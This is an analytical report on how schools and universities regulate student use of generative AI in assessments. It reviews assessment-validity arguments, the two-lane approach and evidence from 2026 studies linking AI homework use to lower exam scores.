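| 2. AI Planning | Use AI for brainstorming, outlining and initial research, then develop the ideas independently |
| 3. AI Collaboration | Use AI to help with drafting, feedback and refinement, and critically evaluate and modify its output |
| 4. Full AI | Use AI for any part of the task, while directing it towards the assignment's goals |
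| 5. AI Exploration | Use AI creatively to solve problems in new ways, in assignments that teachers and students may design together |

At level 1, a student assigned an essay on why Britain abolished the slave trade writes it in a supervised classroom without access to AI. She may still study with a chatbot the night before, because the rule covers only the assessment.

At level 2, she can work at home and ask a chatbot for possible causes, things to read and an outline. It might suggest slave revolts, the moral campaign and the economics of the sugar colonies. She then decides which causes matter, finds the evidence and writes the essay herself. Her teacher could ask for the chatbot's outline alongside her own, with a note on what she changed and why.

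At level 3, she may also have the chatbot draft a paragraph on the economic explanation or criticise her conclusion. She has to check and rework that paragraph, for example by finding the source of a trade figure or cutting a claim that the evidence doesn't support. The teacher now grades her judgement of the argument more than her ability to write it from scratch.

The current scale has no level that bans AI on work done at home, because level 1 requires a controlled environment. A teacher who follows the scale must either move the essay into class or allow at least some planning with AI. The levels also don't separate tutoring use from delegation. A student who only wants comments on her own draft needs level 3, the first level that allows feedback, but level 3 also lets her have the chatbot draft text. A teacher who wants to allow feedback but forbid drafting has to write a separate rule.

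Many institutions use the scale anyway. It is available in more than thirty languages. According to the University of Stirling's *AI Assessment Scale*, the university adopted the scale for all modules in 2025/26 after a trial in two faculties.

A level sets out how students may use AI, and a *disclosure statement* records how they did use it. *Structuring Transparency* (2026) draws this distinction and proposes separate declaration forms for each kind of task. For the level 2 essay, a teacher would learn almost nothing from "I used AI for research". A better statement might be "ChatGPT suggested five causes, and I kept three after checking them against two books". Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* suggests that students also hand in drafts, revision histories and chat transcripts. It also praises the University of Michigan's syllabus templates, which prompt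 staff to give a reason for whatever rule they choose. Disclosure statements and supporting records don't prove how a student used AI, since a student can have one conversation to show the teacher and another to get the essay written.

### What educators prefer

In *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people who teach programming which policy they wanted in their courses. Most (55.1%) chose conditional permission, while 26.5% preferred mostly open use and 18.4% prohibition. Those who wanted conditions generally wanted AI to support students' reasoning rather than supply final answers. Some supporters of open use said it reduces inequities, and supporters of prohibition mainly wanted to prevent shortcuts.

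Ma and colleagues surveyed only 50 educators, and the percentages are consistent with 49 answers (27, 13 and 9). Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way on the 55.1%. This sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through an online platform and through people who passed the survey on. Most respondents were in the United States, and a third had taught for a year or less. All of them taught programming or related courses, mostly to undergraduates, so their answers are very weak evidence of what a history teacher or a primary school would choose.

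The researchers also surveyed 90 students with experience of programming courses. Of these, 55.6% wanted conditional permission too, and only 7.8% chose prohibition. But when asked how AI should respond to a student's request, 62% of educators preferred indirect help such as hints, while 68% of students preferred direct answers.

### Permission to ask and the opportunity to delegate

The main problem with conditional permission is that allowed and forbidden uses can occur in the same conversation. A student who may ask a chatbot why a step in a proof works can ask for the rest of the proof in the next message. A ban forbids any conversation with a chatbot about the assignment, but conditional permission gives the student a good reason to have the chatbot open, so only the content of the conversation shows whether she broke the rule. Furze (2025), in *How (not) to use the AIAS*, accepts much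 of this. He expects many students to respect a level 2 limit but "a sizeable number" not to, and says nobody should use the scale to secure an assessment.

Defenders of permission can reply that nobody can enforce a ban at home, so students can have AI do their homework either way. This applies only to students who would break the ban. Suppose that in a class of 30, 20 students would obey a ban and the other 10 would delegate their work to AI regardless. Permission gives the 20 a tutor, but it also makes it easy for them to delegate. The class probably learns more if two of the 20 start delegating and five of the 10 start asking for explanations instead, but it probably learns less if eight of the 20 start delegating and none of the 10 change.

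Schools can try to shift those numbers by limiting how much help the tool gives. In the survey by Ma and colleagues, the most popular arrangement among both educators and students was to have the instructor set a maximum level of help and let students choose within it. The educators' most common limits were a step-by-step plan and example code, but not a working program. These limits work only while students use the school's tool, and a frustrated student can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab.

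Deakin University's "reverse scaffolding", which Northeastern University describes, instead lets students use AI only for tasks they have already shown they can do alone. They might write a first essay without AI, then use it on later ones and document how. This is close to Willingham's rule for beginners, and it resolves much of the worry about lost practice. But the teacher has to know that the first essay was the student's own work, and telling students not to use AI can't establish that.

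## The case for changing assessments instead of rules

A teacher who bans AI on a take-home essay and one who permits it only for planning both grade a document that nobody saw the students write. A group of assessment researchers, most of them at Australian universities, concludes that the wording of the instruction matters much less than schools suppose. They argue that neither a ban nor a permission makes the grade trustworthy if the task stays the same, so teachers should change the task. Their argument is mainly about evidence work and less about practice work, where the worry is lost learning.

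### Why cheating matters

*Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the main harm of cheating is to validity, because the university certifies that someone can do something when it doesn't know whether they can. Dawson and colleagues find the two usual objections to cheating weak. One is that it is unfair to other students, but in a course that grades against fixed standards, one student's undeserved A doesn't lower anyone else's grade (though it does where a course limits the number of As). The other is that it harms the cheat's own learning, but students also miss out on learning when they take part-time jobs, and no university punishes them for that.

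On this view, a student who had AI write her essay should get no credit for it because the university has no evidence of what she can do. Dawson and colleagues consider this assessment rather than punishment. She may be able to show her ability another way.

A measure against cheating can also do more harm than good. Remote proctoring, in which software watches students during an online exam, may deter some copying, but it can also stop some capable students from showing what they know. An AI detector may catch some AI-written essays but leave teachers too confident about the essays it passes. A high-security multiple-choice test may be harder to cheat on than a realistic take-home project, but much less like the work the course teaches.

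Dawson and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, and they call for studies that weigh the benefits of such measures against all their drawbacks. They know of no research showing that the academic integrity courses many universities require have reduced cheating. They also cite a 2021 study that found more cheating with outside help in exams than in assignments, so supervision doesn't guarantee that students won't cheat. They conclude that an assessment that depends on students not using AI, but can't stop them from using it, isn't much use for high-stakes decisions.

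### Changing the rule or changing the task

Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, use this reasoning to sort universities' responses to AI into two kinds. A *rule-only change* (which they call "discursive") alters what teachers tell students about AI but not the task. A *structural change* alters the task or its conditions so that the assessment's validity doesn't depend on students obeying an instruction.

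An article for general readers, republished by Stuff (2025), gives two examples each of rule-only and structural changes. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is a rule-only change. Replacing the essay with a series of in-class writing tasks, so that the teacher sees the work develop, is a structural change. Similarly, telling students not to use AI to write code is rule-only, while holding a live, graded conversation about the choices they made in the code is structural.

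A complete ban on AI in homework is a rule-only change by this test, and so are traffic-light systems, disclosure forms and most levels of the AI Assessment Scale. They all depend on students understanding the rule and choosing to follow it, and on someone being able to check. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Corbin et al. (2025) on “Talk is cheap”*, lists some of the distinctions students have to make, such as between drafting and editing, or between having a question explained and getting a hint on how to approach it. A more detailed rule may help students who want to follow it, but it also adds distinctions that the teacher can't verify.

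Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion". Real traffic lights work partly because cameras, police and fines enforce them, but a red label on an essay has no such enforcement. Potkalitsky, who writes a newsletter on AI in education, highlights a figure cited by Corbin and colleagues that up to 74% of students at one major institution did not complete their AI declarations properly. Some of those students may have forgotten or misunderstood the form, so the figure doesn't measure dishonesty, but it does show that the university couldn't rely on the declarations as a record of who used AI.

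Corbin and colleagues suggest structural changes other than exams, such as live discussions of a student's developing ideas and later tasks that build on earlier ones. In Glessmer's example from science courses, a tutor signs off the data that students collect in the laboratory. The students must then analyse those data at home, so they can't use a more convenient set invented by AI.

Some redesigns that universities call structural do not stop students from using AI to do the work. Duke Kunshan University's teaching centre recommends planning documents, annotated drafts and reflective commentaries because, it says, they make it harder for AI to replace the student. But a student working at home can have a chatbot write all three. They are good evidence of the student's own work only if the teacher sees some of it being done or questions the student about it in person.

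### One essay and six inferences

Researchers who study testing often treat validity as a chain of inferences, which starts from a piece of work and ends in a decision about the person who did it. *When Students Use AI*, a paper on assessment in universities, names six links and sorts ten threats to validity among them. Suppose a student hands in a 2,000-word take-home essay on why Britain abolished the slave trade, and her university gives it 75 and counts the mark towards a history degree. The university is then relying on all of these claims:

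| Inference | What has to be true of the essay |
|---|---|
| Domain | Explaining an event from evidence is part of the history that the course is meant to teach |
| Scoring | The marker used suitable criteria and applied them accurately, so 75 describes the quality of the essay |
| Generalization | The student would get a similar mark on a similar question, or from another marker |
| Explanation | She got 75 because she can build a historical argument |
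| Extrapolation | She could do comparable work outside the course, for example in a museum |
| Utilization | The university is right to count the mark towards her degree |

If a chatbot wrote the essay, the first three links can still hold. The topic is still history, and 75 may be a fair mark for the text. Even generalization may hold, because the same chatbot could earn her a similar mark on the next take-home essay, so consistent marks don't show that she did the work herself. The explanation link fails, because she got 75 through the chatbot's ability to build a historical argument. The university then has no grounds for thinking that she could do such work unaided, or for counting the mark as evidence that she can.

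If the university bans AI and every student obeys, explanation holds, at least as far as AI is concerned. Extrapolation is then the weak step, because a museum would probably let her use AI, and her mark is little evidence of how well she works with it.

If only some students obey a ban on AI, the marker can't be sure why any essay in the class is good. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 have AI write their essay, and all 30 score at least 70. Of the other 70 students, who write their own, 20 score that high. The marker sees 50 good essays, but students wrote only 20 of them. An honest student's mark of 75 is then poor evidence that she can write history. The ban makes the error worse if it leads the marker to treat all 50 essays as the students' own.

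If the university permits AI without changing the task, a marker still can't tell how much the student contributed. The university could say that a mark of 75 shows what she can produce with a chatbot, which may be worth knowing, but her degree would still imply that she can build the argument herself.

Moving the essay into a supervised room restores confidence that the work is the student's own, but it weakens other conclusions drawn from her mark. With only an hour and no library, she can't search for sources, so the task tests fewer of the skills history requires. One short question is also weaker evidence of how she would do on other questions than a longer piece of work. And if she writes slowly by hand, a low mark may reflect her handwriting speed more than her knowledge of history.

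### Two lanes at the University of Sydney

The University of Sydney now separates assessments that certify students from those that help them learn. Danny Liu (a co-author of *Talk is cheap*) and Adam Bridgeman set out this *two-lane approach* in 2023. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* calls the certifying assessments "secure" and the learning assessments "open".

Secure assessments are supervised, so staff can see which tools students use. They include final exams, tests during the semester, in-class tasks and work on placements. Examiners can generally forbid, limit or allow AI in them. Open assessments include essays, reports, data analyses and quizzes that students do on their own. For these, the framework states that generative AI "cannot be banned, restricted, or controlled". A lecturer who wants an essay written without AI must therefore have students write it under supervision.

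The two can also be combined. In the university's example, a student prepares and gives a presentation with the help of AI, then answers live questions that show whether she understands it. Similarly, a student could write the slave trade essay at home with any tools she liked. Her teacher would then ask why she gave more weight to slave revolts than to the sugar trade, and would count only her answers as proof of what she knows.

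Supervising every assessment would take a great deal of work. In 2024 Sydney's students made over 2.2 million assessment submissions. The university ran about 1,900 exams with over 220,000 student sittings, and about 460 tests during the semester with over 67,000 sittings, or roughly one exam or test sitting for every eight submissions. The university wants to plan secure assessments across a whole degree and concentrate them at a few important points, because supervision is costly and intrusive, and supervisors now have to deal with smart glasses and earpieces.

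The approach is partly in force at the University of Sydney. *Why banning the banning of AI in assessment*, a defence of it from inside the university, reports that the approach is now official policy. Staff sorted assessments into the new categories for the second semester of 2025, and the university planned to repeat the process for the first semester of 2026. Much of the redesign is still to come, according to the university's green paper *Education in the age of AI* (August 2026). The university's procedures for reviewing and amending courses now include a check that graduates meet a minimum standard on every outcome of their degree. But the paper still only proposes the wider use of progression points, where students must show key abilities before moving on, and pass/fail units in basic skills.

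Sorting assignments into categories doesn't improve them. Carrigan, in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, quotes a warning from Corbin and colleagues that merely labelling a task "open" continues the enforcement illusion. Beginners also need independent practice without AI while they learn the foundations of a subject, according to Sydney's green paper, but the university's own framework stops staff from requiring this in open work. Lecturers can supervise practice in class or encourage students to do it at home. A first-year student who ignores them could have AI do every open task and not find out how little she has learned until the next secure one.

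### What Australia's regulator asks for

The Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) regulates Australian universities and colleges. In 2024 it asked every provider for a "credible institutional action plan" on generative AI (iTnews, *Australian higher education providers to be asked for GenAI action plans*). All of them submitted one that July.

TEQSA then commissioned advice on how to carry out the plans. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) stress in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* that their advice isn't prescriptive. It is based on a legal requirement, Threshold Standard 1.4.4, that students demonstrate the learning outcomes of their course. Lodge and colleagues consider it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty, so they give universities three options for any task. Universities can permit AI, accepting that allowing some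 uses in most cases means allowing all of them. They can design the task so that using AI doesn't affect what the task shows about a student's learning, or they can supervise students directly.

Universities can apply these options across a whole degree, in every unit (a single course), or in a mix of both. Planning across the degree needs the fewest secure assessments, but teaching teams have to coordinate, and there are few successful examples in degrees where students choose many of their units. Securing every unit is quicker and leaves lecturers more freedom, but dozens of separate tasks must all be secure.

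In the unit-by-unit version, students must complete the secure task satisfactorily to pass. This condition matters more than the weighting. If secure and open work each counted for half the mark, a student who scored 90 on open work with AI and 10 under supervision would average 50, which is a pass at most Australian universities. *The off-ramp*, a newsletter post critical of the two-lane approach, reports that the University of Melbourne will require at least 50% of every subject to be secure. This student could still pass under that rule unless the university also required a pass in the secure part. Curtin University's *Assessment 2030* also adopts two lanes in its guidance for 2026.

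TEQSA may soon have more power to enforce its standards. In *Address to TEQSA Conference 2026*, Australia's education minister, Clare (2026), promised a bill that would make compliance with the Threshold Standards a condition of registration, let TEQSA order providers to fix breaches, and raise existing civil penalties to more than $2 million. The government introduced the bill in late November, and submissions to a Senate inquiry are due on 15 January 2027, according to Norton (2026), in *TEQSA reform legislation*. Times Higher Education's *Canberra backpedals on strengthened regulatory ‘tools’* (2026) suggests the bill is weaker than the minister promised. Either way, the new powers would cover the standards in general, and TEQSA's advice on AI would remain non-binding.

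The regulator's support is not fully independent of the academic argument, because three of the TEQSA document's eight named authors, Dawson, Bearman and Liu, also make that argument.

### Staff time and the return of exams

Carrigan, who has run a large postgraduate programme, accepts most of the reasoning but doubts that universities have the resources to act on it. Following how each student's work develops requires small classes and stable relationships with teachers. With large classes, he says, universities have to do it through digital platforms, where students can use AI again. A 15-minute conversation with each of 300 students would take 75 hours, or about two working weeks for one lecturer, not counting written feedback.

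Supporters reply that universities should secure far fewer assessments, and secure them better. In a degree with 24 units, holding six such conversations at well-chosen points would take a quarter of the time needed to hold one in every unit. Lodge and colleagues expect that some existing secure assessments would prove unnecessary, which would free staff to work on others. They also warn that the change could be expensive at first and would need continuing coordination. The savings are plausible, but they would come after the costs, so a university short of money may never reach them.

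Supervising written work is easier in schools, because a teacher already sees the same 30 students several times a week. Lee Krempel, a teacher in Baltimore, often has students write essays in class with pen and paper. This requires no extra invigilators, but it takes up lesson time that the teacher would otherwise spend teaching.

A timed exam is the familiar way to secure an assessment when time is short. Lodge and colleagues say that all their routes carry the risk that staff who want something easy will bring back exams that test a narrower range of abilities and make existing inequities worse. Future Campus' *Protecting Integrity but Losing Learning?* points out that universities adopted reflective and collaborative assignments because these suited how students learn, and that no single assessment captures everything a student can do. HEPI's *What generative AI reveals about assessment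 reform in higher education* warns that surface changes, such as replacing essays with presentations, can reproduce the same problems in another format.

Defenders of the two lanes answer that secure assessments don't have to be exams. The University of Sydney lists 13 types, including clinical observation and conversations based on realistic scenarios, and students can still write long essays in the open lane. This answers the objection in principle, but how varied university work remains in practice depends on which types busy lecturers choose, and the formats that best preserve that variety tend to take the most staff time.

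### Students who do badly under supervision

*The off-ramp* argues that the two-lane approach reverses years of progress towards inclusive education. Live, timed assessments make many students anxious and particularly disadvantage those with dyslexia, ADHD or impaired vision or movement. Universities offer adjustments but usually require medical proof, and many students would rather not disclose their condition. Compulsory attendance is also harder for students who live far from campus, have jobs or care for relatives.

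This objection concerns validity as well as fairness. A student with dyslexia may score 50 in a timed essay because she reads slowly, and the explanation link then fails for her just as it does for the student who delegated. Dawson and colleagues count assessment that excludes capable students as a threat to validity in its own right.

A reader who replied to *The off-ramp* called its picture of the secure lane a straw man. The approach can include several attempts, feedback or alternative formats, and an assessment that students must pass needn't be a single frightening event. But the reader admitted having no expertise in accessibility, and the reply deals better with anxiety than with distance or disability. Universities could remove some of the disadvantage by giving everyone generous time, because supervision keeps AI out and a tight time limit adds little. Staff would have to supervise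 for longer, though, and students who can't easily get to campus would be no better off.

### Slow reform and quick rules

A school can write a rule about AI much faster than it can redesign its assessments. Proponents of redesign at the University of Sydney published their idea in 2023, and the university was still redesigning its degrees three years later. Carrigan fears that trust in qualifications could collapse before reform on that scale is finished, and he thinks *Talk is cheap* is too dismissive of rules as an interim measure. Most students probably want to learn and to stay within the rules, so clear expectations help them. Rules also give teachers and students a reason to talk about AI, and let schools handle misconduct cases more precisely.

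Corbin and colleagues reply that time spent refining rules is time not spent redesigning assessments. That is a fair criticism of a university that spends a year wording its traffic-light categories for AI use, but less so of a teacher who adds two sentences to an assignment. Their paper is also conceptual and doesn't measure how many students follow a clear rule. If most do, a rule could protect much of the practice students get from homework, even though it can't make marks trustworthy.

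Queen Mary University of London combines the two. In a comment on Potkalitsky's post, a member of staff says the university uses red only for assessments that are already secure, such as supervised exams and vivas (oral exams). Amber marks open work where AI is optional, and the commenter feels that most of the hard work will have to happen there. Individual lecturers can also start before their whole degree changes. Lodge and colleagues suggest securing one task in each unit as an interim measure, and a lecturer whose students have an essay due next month could begin by asking each student a few questions about it in person.

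## What happened to exam results when students began using AI for homework

Two large studies published in 2026 test whether students learn less when they use AI for homework. Both use records of ordinary schoolwork from before and after chatbots became common. One covers the Chinese secondary students whose exam results campaigners have cited in support of bans, and the other covers users of an American mathematics platform. Because nobody assigned these students to use or avoid AI, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without it. Randomised experiments avoid this problem but usually cover much shorter periods.

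### One county in central China

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county of more than a million people, where GDP per head is a little under $6,000. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked students whether they used generative AI and which month they had started. Almost none had used it in 2022, but about 80% had by the survey. Many started around September 2024 and January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models.

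The researchers matched these answers to school records, which included 30 months of exam results. Students took closed-book exams every month in all their subjects. They also did weekly homework on a digital platform that logged when they opened and submitted each assignment. The bureau had records only from each student's current school, so only students in grades 9 and 12, about a third of the total, had up to three years of results. The rest had one or two.

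Strömberg and colleagues compared how much results changed among AI users and among non-users, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Simply comparing the two groups' results in 2025 would have been misleading if weaker students had been keener to use AI. They expressed every score as a percentage of the average among students who weren't using AI, so a score of 100 equals that average.

In an invented example, a student starts using AI in October 2024. Her score falls 19 points, from 102 in September to 83 the following April. Over the same months, the scores of students who never use AI rise from 100 to 101. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between these two changes, a loss of 20 points.

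This calculation assumes that without AI her score would also have risen by 1. Nobody can check that directly, but adopters and never-adopters had almost identical results in the ten months before the adopters started using AI, with exam scores about 0.2% apart. Their backgrounds were also similar. The largest difference was that 16% of adopters had parents in knowledge-intensive work, compared with 12.5% of never-adopters.

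### Better homework and worse exams

The effects on homework and monthly exams grew for about six months after a student started using AI and then levelled off. These are the full effects, relative to students who never took it up:

| Outcome | Effect of taking up AI | Time since starting |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | up 18% | 6–10 months |
| Time per homework assignment | down 19 minutes, from 64 to 45 | 6–10 months |
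| Monthly closed-book exams | down 20% | 6–10 months |
| High school entrance exam | down 24% | two years or more |
| College entrance exam | down 18% | two years or more |

The fall in monthly exam scores was smaller, at 13%, when averaged over all the months since each student started using AI. The researchers calculate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average score for the whole county, including students who never used it, by 9.9%. They multiplied the estimated effect by the share of students using AI. They didn't compare the county with others, which would be a useful check because every county in the province takes the same entrance exams.

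The entrance exams matter more to students because they determine which high school and college a student can attend. They also cover several years of work, which probably explains why scores took longer to fall. A student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material for a June 2025 entrance exam without it. Entrance exam scores fell by only about 7% across all adopters, recent and early.

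The evidence is weaker for entrance exams than for monthly exams because students take each entrance exam only once. The researchers had no earlier score on the same exam, so they used the last monthly exam before adoption as the baseline. A second method, which controlled for class and family background, gave similar losses after two years (23% on the high school entrance exam and 14% on the college one). The 12th graders had taken the high school entrance exam in June 2022, when almost none of them had used AI. Those who later adopted AI and those who never did scored equally well, so the gap after adoption doesn't seem to come from an earlier difference in ability.

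### Which students and subjects lost most

The average loss of 20% on monthly exams hides large differences:

| Group | Loss on monthly exams, 6–10 months after starting |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Science and mathematics | about 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Grades 7–9 | 24% |
| Grades 10–12 | 17% |
| Top third of students before AI | 24% |
| Bottom third of students before AI | 16% |
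| Up to one hour of AI a week | 5% |
| Five hours of AI a week or more | 30% |

Teachers told the researchers that high school students had more supervised work and less freedom to use AI, which may be why older students lost less. Boys lost slightly more than girls (21.6% compared with 18.4%). The longer hours boys reported spending with AI explain most of that gap.

Exam results here fell most among the strongest students, which contradicts a common assumption in the debate over equality that strong students benefit most from AI. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak students only because the strong students' results fell further, possibly because they had been learning more from their homework and so had more to lose by skipping it.

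The loss also shrank over time. Among students who had started using AI five months earlier, it was about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025. It shrank by a similar amount when the researchers followed a single group of early adopters throughout, so a change in the kind of student taking up AI doesn't explain the decline. Students or teachers may have been learning to limit the damage. The data stop in mid-2025, so they don't show whether the improvement continued as the tools got better at schoolwork.

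### Fast homework as a sign of delegation

Strömberg and colleagues couldn't see what students typed into their chatbots, so they inferred delegation (they call it "homework outsourcing") from speed. Students who didn't use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment. The researchers counted an AI user who took less than 50 minutes as delegating, and one who took less than 45 as delegating fully. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were delegating by this measure and 50% fully. The students who worked this fast had very high homework scores and very low exam scores.

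The other 19% spent about as long on homework as students without AI. They got higher homework scores and similar exam scores. They had been average students before they started using AI, so unusual ability doesn't explain why they avoided the loss in exam scores.

The time a student spends on homework is partly a result of using AI, so this finding doesn't show that AI is harmless as long as students put in the time. Comparing only students who spent equally long on homework leaves out those who lost most, the ones whom AI led to stop working. The students who kept up their hours may also have had stricter parents or a better idea of how to study. Strömberg and colleagues warn against treating the link between time and exam scores as causal, and doubt that simply requiring longer homework would restore what students lost. Even the 19% did no better in exams than students without AI, so these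 results show no sign of the gains that supporters of AI tutoring hope for.

The reduction in homework time also seems too small to explain the whole drop in exam scores. Students in the county studied 42 to 44 hours a week, and AI cut their homework by 2.2 to 2.8 hours, or 5% to 6% of their study time, while exam scores fell by 20%. The researchers suggest that homework is an especially productive kind of study, that students who skip it get less out of later lessons, and that students who delegate weekend homework probably delegate smaller weekday tasks too. All three explanations are plausible, but the data don't show how much each contributes.

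Homework scores became misleading for teachers. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores tended to go with worse exam results. Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling students about the long-run harm of delegating homework to AI, giving closed-book exams more weight, and having parents and teachers monitor effort instead of scores. They didn't test any of these measures or a ban.

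### Why the effect looks so large

The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, calls this fall extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. He compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

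Part of the explanation is that the 1.4 SD refers to each student's average across seven to nine subjects. Most students do better in some subjects than in others, and these differences partly cancel out in an average, so students' averages lie closer together than their scores in any one subject. A loss that affects every subject doesn't cancel out, so it is larger relative to this smaller spread. In mathematics alone, students lost 22 points, or 0.84 SD, with a standard deviation of 26.2 points. Across all subjects, they lost 20 points, or 1.4 SD, with a standard deviation of 14.7. Most education research reports effects on single subjects, so 0.84 SD is the fairer figure to compare with other studies. It is still very large, enough to move a median student to about the 20th percentile.

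Strömberg and colleagues say that averaging cut the spread roughly in half. If eight subjects have equal spreads and the average correlation between them is *r*, the spread of the average is √((1 + 7*r*)/8) times the spread of one subject. Halving the spread requires an *r* of about 0.14, which means that a student's score in one subject barely predicts the score in another. School subjects usually correlate much more strongly than that. Differences in difficulty between schools' exams might account for some of the discrepancy, but anyone trying to replicate the study should look into it.

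The effect size also depends on which months the standard deviation covers. The standard deviation of 14.7 points includes months after students had started using AI, when the gap between users and non-users had widened the spread. In September 2022 the standard deviation among future adopters was only 11.4 points, so a loss of 20 points would be about 1.8 SD.

### Remembered dates and other explanations

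*Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026), a podcast episode about the study, lists three limitations in its summary: students reported their own AI use, the platform measured homework time only indirectly, and the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The third is the least worrying. Teachers at each school wrote the monthly exams, but students in grades 9 and 12 also took county-wide exams with the same questions in every school, and AI adopters' scores on the county-wide exams fell by about 23%. Scores also fell on the entrance exams, which outside experts write and grade.

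The dates students gave for when they started using AI are a bigger problem. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for each app, but the researchers don't know how many did. Exam scores didn't start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if those dates were too late. But some dates may have been too early, perhaps because students opened an account months before using it much, and that would make the loss seem to build up more slowly than it did. Strömberg and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the six-month build-up, but it wouldn't change the size of the full loss.

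Some of the early dates are hard to believe. The single group of early adopters the researchers followed said they had started in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Even after that, students in mainland China needed a VPN to reach it, and Doubao, one of the most popular Chinese chatbots, didn't launch until August 2023. These students may have misremembered or used an earlier, weaker tool. Either way, it is odd that students who started that autumn already showed a loss of about 25% in early 2023. The entrance exam results after two years also depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, when few students in the county used AI. The evidence for a large loss within a year is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how the loss developed over two or three years.

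Something else that happened to students around the time they started using AI could have lowered their results. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to find work elsewhere in China. The children they leave behind often do worse at school and might also turn to AI for help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such shocks would also have hit students who weren't using AI, especially in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used it. Yet only five students who weren't using AI saw their results fall by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes accepts that shocks can't be the whole explanation but thinks the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller than the paper reports.

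Schools didn't react to these large losses, possibly because they were hard to notice. According to the researchers, the county average had fallen only 3.4% by June 2024, because few students were using AI. A teacher usually sees a student in one subject, where falls of 20% are less unusual, occurring in about 4% of monthly observations even among students without AI. Parents and students could see the results in every subject, but they may not have blamed AI for a decline that took months.

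### Word problems and graph problems on ALEKS

The second study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records run from 2015 to 2025 and cover students from Grade 5 to college algebra. The study does not rely on anyone's memory of when they started using AI.

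The researchers compared two types of problem rather than comparing students. A student can copy a word problem, such as one about mixing two solutions, into a chatbot and get the answer within seconds. In a graph problem, the student has to read a plot and then move points or lines on the screen, which was much harder to delegate to the chatbots of the time. If the pandemic or shorter attention spans had changed how students study, the time they spent on both types should have changed.

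Students spent about as long on graph problems after ChatGPT's release as before. Older students spent less and less time on word problems. The table shows how far time on word problems had fallen relative to graph problems after eleven quarters (nearly three years), with the range of values that fit the data:

| Level | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
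| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College algebra | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The college figure, a fall of about 27% in the time students spend, comes from a steady decline of 2.8% a quarter over eleven quarters. Each decline applies to a time that has already shrunk, so the total is smaller than the 31% given by adding the eleven declines together. After eleven quarters, students spend 0.972^11, or about 73%, as long as before. The researchers worked with logarithms, where the decline is 0.02844 a quarter, and exp(−11 × 0.02844) − 1 gives −26.9%.

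This is the end point of a fitted curve, and the average fall over the whole period was smaller. When the researchers assumed a single drop at ChatGPT's release instead of a growing one, they estimated falls of 10% for college and 14% for high school. A growing decline fits the data better and is what one would expect if more students took up AI each quarter. College and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems before ChatGPT, and allowing for that trend makes the later falls larger, at about 36% and 37%.

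According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column by the education reporter Jill Barshay, the average time older students spent on a word problem fell from about four minutes to less than three. The researchers believe some students who spend only seconds on a problem are pulling the average down. If so, many others may still be working much as they did before.

### The same problems under supervision

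Students can work faster without using AI, and ALEKS doesn't record what they do in other windows. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore looked at a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course new students may take. Some students take it at a supervised test centre and others at home. The researchers had 12.2 million response times, about 4.5 million of them from supervised tests.

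In unsupervised tests, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters. In supervised tests it didn't change, and the data rule out a change of more than about 3% in either direction. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too. This contrast, drawn from a very large sample, is the study's best evidence that AI caused the faster work. The evidence comes from tests rather than homework, but students practising on ALEKS at home had at least as much opportunity to use a chatbot.

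### Whether students remembered less

To find out whether students also learned less, the researchers compared answers to randomly assigned questions on the placement test before and after ChatGPT's release. Students usually take the test once without supervision, practise on ALEKS, and then take it again. Each time, the software picks 29 questions to suit the student and adds one at random.

On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a student who gets 80% of word problems right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. The FutureEd column describes a much larger fall, from about 80% to about 60%, which would mean the odds fell by more than 60%, not 25%.

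On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%, probably because students were using AI during the test. A college that relied on these results would have concluded that its students were getting better at word problems.

The finding on supervised tests is far less certain than the findings on time. It is based on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, fewer than five per question in a typical quarter. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 44% fall in the odds to a 2% fall. In one check, the researchers randomly shuffled the "word problem" label among the questions a thousand times, and 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the real one. The share was 2.7% when they shuffled labels only among questions of similar difficulty.

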